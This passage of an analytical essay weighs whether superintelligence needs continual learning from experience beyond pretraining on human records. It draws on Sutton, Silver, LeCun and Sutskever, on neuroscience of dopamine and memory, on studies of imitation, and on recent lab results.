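Sutton and Javed use the same reasoning against training on generated data. Sutton says that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the world itself, and that an agent certainly can't learn from it what is going on in somebody else's mind. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Engineers would need a good understanding of the task before they could generate suitable data, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for them.

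This is a good argument that a capable system needs to keep adapting, but it doesn't establish that the system has to do so by changing its weights. The device with one number would work just as well if the number were written in a notebook, and a language model makes the same adjustment when it reads today's temperature in its context. Javed accepts that some adaptation can happen in context but thinks a system also needs to update its weights.

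### Updating models after release

Some companies already do this. When the interviewers from Sequoia raised the example of Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model changes in response to what programmers do with its suggestions, Javed agreed that this was continual learning. Cursor described the method in 2025. The model gets a reward of 0.75 if a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

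0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above one in four. The reward measures what a person did with the suggestion and not what an expert thought of it, which makes it grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense.

Javed objects that the model learns from a large batch of data from many people. Mixing their data protects the model from forgetting, but a programmer who wants to teach it something unusual has to compete with everyone else's data. Javed says the same method would destroy what the model already knew if it used only one person's data.

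Researchers have found several ways to reduce forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had learned a new task equally well, some by RL and others by imitating supplied answers. The models trained with RL forgot less of what they could do before. RL reinforces answers that a model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model, which helps preserve old knowledge. This reliance on existing answers also makes it hard for RL to discover new ones.

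In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues changed only the parts of a model that were used unusually heavily in processing a new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts cut the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89 per cent. Their method cut it by 11 per cent and taught the new facts just as well. The method resembles Sutton's separate step sizes, with most of the weights held fixed.

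A model can also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model rewrite a passage and then trained it on the result. They tested the model with questions about the passage, which it could no longer see. It answered 33.5 per cent correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0 per cent after RL had taught it to write more useful training material. But when it learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

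*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) connects learning in context with learning in the weights more directly. A model can usually perform a task better with a demonstration in its context than without one. The method uses the model with the demonstration as a teacher and trains a copy without it to give the same answers. The weights then hold what the model first learned in context, which frees the context for something else.

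### Is a good enough memory all a model needs?

People who think that language models can do without further weight changes expect general skills to stay in the weights and everything specific to a user or a job to go in the context or in files, much as installing a program changes a computer's memory but not its processor. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, suggested such a division to Sutton and Javed. One practical advantage is that a person can read a model's notes, correct a mistake in them or delete somebody's private details, none of which is easy with weights. Another is that a bad note does less damage than a bad update, because removing the note restores the model exactly.

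Results on ARC-AGI-3 make this view considerably stronger than it was at the start of 2026. Models with fixed weights now learn the rules of unfamiliar games from fewer actions than people need. If models keep getting better at using their context with each new version, most of the learning that Sutton wants to happen in the weights might happen in context instead, and the rest could happen when developers regularly retrain the models.

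Sutton objects that creating a language model meant forming an enormous number of new concepts, entirely by changing its weights, and that this stops when the model is released. Notes can combine concepts the model already has, but the model still has to interpret the notes using those concepts. Javed compares this with people who lose *proprioception*, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note saying "watch your feet" would give them the right idea on the first day, but they would still need years of practice.

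The comparison is convincing for physical skills but less so for work that is mainly reading and writing. A lawyer who joins a new firm learns many things that would fit in a file, such as the clients' names and which judge dislikes long submissions. She also gets faster and develops a sense of which cases will settle, and she might find it hard to write down how. A model that has to look everything up uses extra computation each time, whereas it can use knowledge in its weights without rereading anything. A person or model writing a summary also has to decide what to leave out before knowing what will matter.

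None of the experiments compares keeping notes with updating weights over months of real work. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are too short to need changes to the weights, and the studies of new updating methods mostly measure whether a model can recall facts or learn a few tasks in a row, which a model with good notes might do equally well. In a fairer test, two copies of a model would do the same unfamiliar job for a year. Both would keep notes, but only one would also update its weights, and researchers would check whether the copy that relies on notes alone stops improving.

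## Do animals and people use separate mechanisms for the two?

If learning from records and learning from experience need different mechanisms, brains might contain one for each. Animals learn from what happens to them, and people also learn from what others have done and written. Neuroscientists have found several ways in which the brain divides learning between systems, but none of these divisions is between learning from records and learning from experience.

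### Three kinds of teaching signal

Scientists long thought that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and the basal ganglia, deep inside it, controlled movement. By the 1990s, experiments had found both active in too many other tasks for movement to be their only function. Doya (1999), in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?*, proposed classifying brain structures by how they learn instead of by what they are for. On his view, the cerebellum specialises in *supervised learning*, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning, and the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in *unsupervised learning*.

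These kinds of learning differ in the signal that guides them. In supervised learning, the error has a direction. If a coach tells an archer that a shot went ten centimetres too far left, the archer knows what to correct. A score of six out of ten is a reward, which measures how good the shot was but doesn't show what to change. An archer who only watches arrows fly gets neither signal, but can still learn how arrows usually behave in the wind, which is unsupervised learning.

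The cerebellum's wiring suits supervised learning. Each of its Purkinje cells receives about 200,000 inputs from one set of fibres and a single input from a climbing fibre. The climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, for example when an image slips across the retina. If it fires together with one of the other inputs, that input's connection weakens. In the cortex, by contrast, a connection strengthens when its input coincides with the cell's response, which requires no error signal.

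Later evidence supports the proposal better for the cortex than for the cerebellum. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Mice that saw images without any reward showed most of the same neural changes as mice that learned a task using the same images. Only the mice that learned the task developed a signal that predicted reward. In the cerebellum, researchers have found signs that it represents expected reward, and they have traced pathways between it and the basal ganglia that bypass the cortex. The cerebellum may therefore take part in reinforcement learning too.

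Even in its original form, Doya's division does not separate learning from records and learning from experience. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes the error in the cerebellum's "supervised" learning as the difference between the feedback an animal expected from a movement and the feedback it got. The animal has to move to receive this error, which doesn't come from a teacher with the right answers. The cortex also learns from the animal's own senses. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) compares a baby's first months to pretraining, though a baby learns from what it sees and hears, and a language model learns mostly from what people chose to write.

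### Learning to act by predicting reward

The best evidence for reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release there. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes experiments in which a monkey saw a light, touched a lever and got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

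An algorithm that Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s produces the same pattern. *Temporal-difference learning* keeps a prediction V of the reward still to come and corrects it using the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that arrives and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the errors are:

| Event | Reward r | V(next) | V(now) | Error δ |
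|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After training, light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice arrives | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The light still produces an error after training because nothing predicts when it will come on. Each error changes the prediction by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the first drop of juice raises the prediction from 0 to 0.10, and the second raises it to 0.19.

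The formula also explains *blocking*. A rat learns that a light predicts food, and then gets food after the light and a sound together. It learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and the error is zero. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe an experiment in which stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons made it learn about the second cue. This suggests that the dopamine signal causes learning and doesn't merely accompany it.

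Learning to act therefore depends on prediction. In Doya's model, the same error improves the prediction of reward and makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than predicted. This error plays the same role as the advantage A in the chess example, where a move became more likely if it raised the player's expected result. These predictions are about the animal's own future, so they can change when its behaviour does, whereas a prediction of what somebody wrote does not depend on what the reader does.

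### More than one dopamine signal

Many laboratories have replicated the basic finding in different species, but Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may be about to substantially revise or abandon the theory. One reason is that dopamine also responds to surprises that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, such as A followed by B. Dopamine responses to B shrank faster than responses to A, which nothing predicted. When B came first, the response to it returned at once. The same chemical can therefore signal errors in predicting both events and reward, which counts against a strict separation of the two in the brain.

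A second signal is even closer to next-token prediction. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one part of the basal ganglia, dopamine signalled how unexpected the mouse's own action was. The signal shrank as the mouse's choices became predictable and grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound, but making the reward larger or smaller did not significantly change it.

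In the simplest version of such a rule, an action that the brain predicted with probability p produces an error of 1 − p. Next-token training raises the network's score for the recorded token in proportion to the same quantity. The mouse in effect does behaviour cloning on its own past behaviour. On its own, this would reinforce bad habits as readily as good ones, and Greenstreet and colleagues found that it can't by itself support learning from reward. Combined with the reward signal, it helps stabilise successful choices.

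Another challenge comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), which reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so six pairings of a cue and a reward spread over an hour teach as much as sixty in the same time. Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this, and the paper proposes that the brain instead looks back from a reward to what came before it. If so, prediction may still guide action, but the formula above would not describe how animals learn to predict.

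### Fast and slow memory

Another division is between systems that learn quickly and systems that learn slowly. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. But he kept his older memories and his general intelligence. Patients with such damage can also still gradually learn skills, such as tracing a figure while looking at it in a mirror.

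*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this pattern with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores an episode quickly and reactivates it many times. Each reactivation changes the cortex slightly, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. In rats, hippocampal damage within a day of an experience left no detectable memory of it, while later damage did much less harm. Recordings also showed that hippocampal neurons that were active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again as it slept.

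To see why one system would struggle to do both jobs, suppose a driver wants to remember where she parked today and also where spaces are usually free. A single estimate that she updates by

new estimate = old estimate + a × (today's place − old estimate)

can't serve both purposes. If a is 1, the estimate is exactly today's place and contains nothing about any other day. If a is 0.01, it becomes a good long-run average, but today's place contributes only 1 per cent.

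A network that learns quickly also suffers from catastrophic forgetting, the problem that makes language models hard to update. If it trains on many birds in mixed order, it learns what they have in common, but if it then trains only on penguins, it might predict that robins can't fly either. Replaying old episodes among new ones lets the cortex learn about penguins without forgetting that robins can fly.

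People use both fast and slow memory whether they learn from records or from experience, so the division between fast and slow memory doesn't match the one between records and experience. For example, someone who reads a novel remembers particular scenes and slowly absorbs the author's vocabulary, and someone who walks to work remembers today's accident and slowly learns the route. In a language model, fast and slow memory more closely match the context, which stores a new fact at once, and the weights, which hold general knowledge. Training a model to give the same answers without a demonstration as it gave with one is then a little like replay.

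### Do animals imitate?

Learning from other people's behaviour is the closest natural equivalent to learning from a library. Sutton told Patel that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but know of no basic process for imitation. He said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how.

Behaviour cloning needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, but a baby who hears a word gets only the sound, not the movements of the tongue and throat that produced it. The baby has to find those movements by trial and error.

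A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song resembles it. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing noises that made some notes sound wrong. The neurons fired less after a spoiled note, and more when a note the experimenters often spoiled came out clean. This suggests that the finch learns to sing by trial and error, as Sutton would expect, but the song it is aiming for comes from another bird. The finch really does imitate, but it may not need a separate learning mechanism to do so.

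Evidence that human babies imitate from birth is weak. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no evidence of imitation. The babies stuck out their tongues just as often when adults did other things. Meltzoff and others disputed the study's methods. A meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021) found a positive average effect, but its size depended on which researchers ran the experiment and not on any of 13 differences in method. Either some researchers know how to detect the effect, or their choices in collecting and analysing data produced it.

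Older children certainly copy, sometimes even steps that do nothing. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect. Both groups copied this useless step when the box was opaque, but when it was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the step while the children kept doing it. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) found that children went on copying useless steps even after an adult told them to leave out anything silly.

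This *overimitation* varies between cultures. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) found much less of it in young children of the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people in the Congo Basin. Psychologists disagree about whether children believe the useless steps do something or regard them as the proper way to behave. On either explanation, the children copy much more than their own observation of the box would justify.

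### Skills that nobody worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people survive largely on skills that no individual could have invented. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide compounds. Tukano people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, leave the solid part for two days and then bake it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but eating cassava prepared this way may still poison people over years.

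Trial and error would probably lead a cook to drop the extra steps in preparing cassava. Suppose leaving one out makes one person in twenty ill ten years later. A family of ten then has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of nobody getting ill, and if somebody does, the family has little reason to blame a step it skipped a decade earlier. A child who copies everything, including what looks pointless, is safer than one who experiments. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

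Patel put Henrich's argument to Sutton, using the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Sutton accepted it but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Earlier in the interview, Patel had pointed out that no other animal can go to the moon, and Sutton had answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. They may both be right, since a small addition to the mechanism can make an enormous difference to what a species can do. Chimpanzees also learn by trial and error, but they accumulate far fewer techniques over hundreds of generations than people do.

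Henrich's argument also depends on experience, because somebody had to try each step first, and groups whose methods worked were more likely to survive and be copied. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show why copying can't replace learning from experience. Some individuals in his model learn for themselves, which takes effort, while others copy without that effort. Copiers do better when they are rare. But as they spread in a changing environment, they increasingly copy one another's outdated behaviour, until they do no better than those who learn for themselves. In later models, copying helps the whole population if individuals copy selectively, for example by experimenting only when copying fails.

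### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

The psychologist Alison Gopnik draws a related distinction between transmitting knowledge and finding the truth. She compares language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. A child also explores, forms theories about how things work and revises them.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). In one task, children and language models chose between a ruler, a teapot and a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, GPT-4 did so about 76 per cent of the time, and older models did much worse. The difference between GPT-4 and the children was fairly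 small, and the children saw pictures while the models read text. In another task, children experimented with a machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it, and they often worked out its rule. Language models that read descriptions of the children's experiments did poorly.

Later tests complicate this contrast. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own experiments on a similar machine. The models reliably found the rule when any one of the right blocks could activate the machine, but struggled when it took two together. Adults have the same difficulty, and preschool children had done better than adults in an earlier experiment by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and others. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, so the earlier failures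 did not reflect a permanent limitation of language models. But Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that predicting text is enough to learn how to discover such rules.

### What brains can establish

Brains show that a single system can learn regularities without reward, learn actions from reward, store an episode after seeing it once and copy other individuals, all without a separate training phase. The dopamine experiments suggest that these abilities can share parts.

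Evidence from animals and people can't show that every intelligence needs the same arrangement, because brains work under constraints that computers don't have. A developer can store training data exactly and present it in random order, which an animal can't do with its experiences, and this removes one of the reasons for having a hippocampus. Developers can also copy a trained network millions of times, while every child has to learn to speak from the beginning because people can't copy the connections in one brain to another. And because all mammals inherited their basic brain plan from a common ancestor, finding it in thousands of species doesn't count as thousands of independent tests.

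Sutton argues that supervised learning from examples of the right action can't be basic to intelligence, because squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Squirrels do show that an animal can become competent without such examples, but they give little evidence of how far a system could get with them, because squirrels have no written record to learn from.

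## Does superintelligence need both?

Squirrels learn without written knowledge, while frontier language models start from it, so neither shows whether a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every way that matters, would need both kinds of learning. The answer depends on what "need" means. A baker with enough flour and patience could learn to make sourdough without a recipe, so the recipe isn't *necessary*. It isn't *sufficient* either, because ovens differ and the baker has to adjust. But for nearly everyone, it is the most *efficient* way to start. People arguing about superintelligence often defend one of these three claims with evidence for another.

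Reading can't settle every question, so some experience is necessary, but a system could leave the experiments to people. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would work this way, since it would explain and predict without acting. Human records are less clearly necessary. A system could in principle discover physics without them, but it could hardly surpass human lawyers without reading the law.

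### Experience alone

David Silver is trying to build superintelligence from experience alone. In January 2026 he became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a "superlearner". The superlearner would discover all knowledge from its own experience, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (Cooley, 2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company. The $1.1 billion financing valued the company at $5.1 billion, and the investors include Nvidia, Google and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). By September it had hired six people as "cofounders",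 including Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DeepMind's automated search for learning rules and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, 2026).

In an interview with *Wired* in April, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports the remarks in Portuguese, along with his view that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics by itself. The comparison is about supply and doesn't rule out starting with human data, just as people used electricity from coal to build solar panels.

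Ineffable's investors describe a stricter plan. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin promise "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". They say that removing human data from AlphaGo and relying on self-play raised its Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. The ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper suggest a smaller gain from removing human data. The version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185, but AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and used the same newer network design and learning algorithm as Zero, had 4,858. So 1,119 of the 1,446 points came with human data still in use. Removing it could have added at most the other 327, and Master also kept some hand-designed inputs that Zero lacked.

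Evolution is better evidence that experience can be enough. EQT Ventures, another of the investors, points out in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that evolution had no earlier intelligence to imitate and still produced minds that can discover mathematics. This supports the claim that human records aren't necessary in principle, but it gives little indication of how much time and resources an AI would need without them, since evolution took billions of years and used a whole planet. It may not even show that intelligence was likely to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it happened, even if it happens on only one planet in a trillion.

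Huang and Lin also say that a superlearner could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology. That is plausible for mathematics, because anyone who starts from the same axioms can prove the same theorems. But English is a set of conventions, and nothing in physics implies that "dog" means a dog. An agent might invent its own language, but to learn ours it has to hear or read what people say. In *The Shape of the Ask*, rustj raises a related difficulty for Silver's programme, which is how such a system would learn about other minds. Talking to people would count as experience, but much of what they told it would be human knowledge that is already recorded.

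Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, Sutton's big world hypothesis counts against it as much as against generated data, because an agent could master every world its designers built and still know only what they had thought to include.

### Sutton's quarter

Silver and Sutton wrote their 2025 essay together, but Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, makes a weaker claim than Ineffable's investors do. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objected that learning stops afterwards. He also said a system's experience should include exposure to human culture. Sutton expects people will eventually copy robots that already know a great deal instead of training each new one from the internet. So Oak considers continual learning necessary and welcomes human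 knowledge as a starting point.

*The Bitter Lesson* argues that search and learning overtake methods built on human knowledge because they keep improving with more computation. Sutton told Sequoia that language models are an example of both scaling computation and relying on human knowledge. Enormous amounts of computation made them far more capable, but they also depend on human text, and the internet is finite.

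"The Bitter Lesson" includes chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision among its examples. In chess and Go, more computation could produce more experience, because a program can play millions of games in a few days. But a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many chips are available. A thousand copies of an agent could run a thousand trials at once, but if each trial depends on the result of the one before, ten trials still take fifty years. Outside simulators, learning from experience may not scale with computation as the lesson requires.

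Sutton's answer is that the agent should learn its own model of the world and practise in that. Javed added that an agent can correct its own model when something unexpected happens, whereas a simulator that people built stays wrong until they notice. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, outlines how an agent might do this in a cycle of five steps. Suppose a household robot notices that it matters whether the kettle is full:

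1. It constructs a *feature*, "the kettle is full".
2. It sets itself the *subtask* of making the feature true.
3. It learns an *option*, a way of acting that achieves the subtask and then stops.
4. It learns a *model* of the option, which predicts what the kitchen will be like afterwards and how much reward it will have gained or lost on the way.
5. It *plans* with that model, treating "fill the kettle" as a single step.

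The last step can greatly reduce the number of sequences the robot has to consider. If making coffee takes 100 small movements and the robot has four to choose from each time, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 61 digits. If the robot has learned ten options and coffee takes five of them, there are only 100,000. The new options also provide material for further features, so the robot can build abstractions on top of one another without being told which ones to form.

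OaK is an outline, and every part of it has to learn continually. Sutton and Javed say there is still no good algorithm for doing this in large networks. Sutton also told Sequoia that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it, which is too strong because MuZero did so in board games. Javed's narrower version of the claim, which covers only models built on abstractions the system found for itself, is easier to defend.

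In the same interview, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that fluent use of language is 20 per cent or a quarter of intelligence. He gave no way to measure this, and it is hard to think of one because abilities don't simply add up. A system with every ability except language couldn't read a paper or ask for help. The estimate is best read as shorthand for what he thinks language models lack, mainly continual learning, self-made abstractions and planning with a learned model.

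Javed argues from scientific revolutions that these are necessary. He says people can't hand a system the next paradigm, so it must find one "through its own experience", and he mentions Einstein as the usual example. But Einstein's case partly supports the other side. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, a difference later measured at about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915. He needed a new abstraction, as Javed says, but like Kepler he could rely on other people's observations. Forming new concepts and collecting new data are separate abilities, so a system might form new concepts while depending on others for the data.

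### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Most large laboratories assume they can start with a model trained on human records and add as much RL as they can. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* says that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect a lot more progress from language models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by Anthropic's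 own models.

The best argument for this route is that a language model with frozen weights may be good enough to help invent continual learning, even if continual learning turns out to be essential for superintelligence. Sutton and Javed could be right about everything a superintelligence needs, and the laboratories could still build one before they do, with machines doing much of the research.

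Javed gave Sequoia a reason to doubt this. He thinks the field is in a local minimum, where any move towards the new algorithms makes results worse before it makes them better, and that large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to found Core Automation, similarly said that OpenAI has become too commercial to have room for such fundamental research. Automated researchers could have the same problem, because if they are rewarded for improving this month's model, that is what they will learn to do. A laboratory could reward them for longer-term research instead, but it would take years to find out which research was good, and RL works best with quick feedback.

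Mathematics gives quick answers, and this approach has gone furthest beyond the record there. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can match specialists on questions they have settled.

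In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can't lie and a proof that the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, holds for one special class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original, and some of AlphaProof's training problems went wrong at this step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have to check those by reading them, which is slower.

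If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct and new, a system that starts from human text isn't confined to what people have already worked out. That would count against the view that human data sets a fixed ceiling on whatever comes after it, but not against the narrower claim that imitation alone has a ceiling, since frontier models also learn by RL. It also wouldn't surprise Sutton, because he distinguishes mathematics from learning the consequences of actions in the physical world.

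### A new design

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, thinks that text is the wrong data to learn from and that trial and error should be a small part of learning. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction without labels is the sponge, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. He often argues by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as a large language model is trained on. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eye sees is the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason.

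LeCun's proposed design, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), learns to predict summaries. In a film of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how every leaf will move, and a model trained to do so will waste most of its computation. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) turns what it has seen and what comes next into two lists of numbers, which can leave out the leaves, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Turning every input into the same list would make the predictions perfect but useless, so the training has to prevent this.

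*V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tried this on robots. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of an arm's movements from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it searched for movements whose predicted result was close to that picture, and it could pick up and move objects in two laboratories it had never trained in. The experiment shows that a good predictor may need little data about actions. It doesn't show that a robot can do without its own experience once it is in use, because both kinds of training data were recordings.

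LeCun has been wrong about what text contains. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn it. Language models were soon answering such questions easily. He could still be right about folding laundry, where describing the result is much easier than producing it, but his earlier mistake is a reason to give less weight to his confidence about the limits of text.

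Ilya Sutskever, founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, bases his view on how badly models generalise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so quickly, but people also learn algebra and programming from few examples, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning and not just better prior knowledge. The superintelligence he envisions would be more like a very able teenager who could learn any job by doing it than an expert in everything.

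Sutskever said he had ideas about how to build such a learner but wouldn't describe them, so nobody outside his company can assess them. On ARC-AGI-3, models have also narrowed the gap he described, although the ones that learn its games quickly have had far more training than any person gets.

*Situation Perception* (Yuan and Chua, 2026) argues that superintelligence needs both kinds of learning. Yuan and Chua say a system must simulate what would follow from its possible actions, compress its past into reusable concepts, and choose actions that test and improve its simulator. Without that last ability, they say, prediction and memory produce "an inert oracle rather than an autonomous agent". That is true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether an oracle could be superintelligent. The paper has no experiments but proposes tests, including one in which a system must play a new game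 without a manual, work out the rules, and adapt when a later level changes them. Frontier models now do much of this in ARC-AGI-3, so either they already have a good part of what Yuan and Chua say is missing or the test doesn't measure it.

Silver seemed to want both in 2025. His essay with Sutton describes an era of simulation, in which programs like AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge but only in narrow domains, followed by an era of human data, in which systems gained breadth but lost that ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The next era, they wrote, would "reconcile" the two. They didn't say this required discarding human data, and AlphaProof, one of their main examples, had started from human proofs. The clean start that Huang and Lin describe goes further than the essay's arguments support.

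### What would tell them apart

A system that became broadly capable without any human data would show that such data isn't necessary, provided its designers hadn't built human knowledge into its environment. A simulated world with laboratories, markets and well-chosen puzzles contains a great deal of human knowledge. To guard against this, the designers could finalize the world before outsiders choose tests in fields the designers hadn't prepared for.

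Such a system still might not be the most efficient. To find out, researchers would have to train one system with human data and one without, and plot how each improves with computation. Suppose the pretrained system starts at 40 points on some broad test and gains 5 with every tenfold increase in computation, while the other starts at 0 and gains 15. Their scores would be equal at 60 points, after four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the original computation. If the second system gained only 7 points each time, it would need twenty tenfold increases to catch up, which nobody will ever pay for. If Sutton's lesson holds, the lines will cross. In Go they crossed within a day, but nobody has plotted them for anything as broad as science.

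The year-long trial of a model that keeps notes but never updates its weights would also test the laboratories' assumption, with two changes. The job would be in a field that didn't exist when the model's training ended, such as operating a new kind of instrument, and the model would work alongside people who were also new to the field. If the model kept up with them all year, Sutton and Sutskever would have to give up much of their position. If it fell behind, they would have the evidence they now lack.

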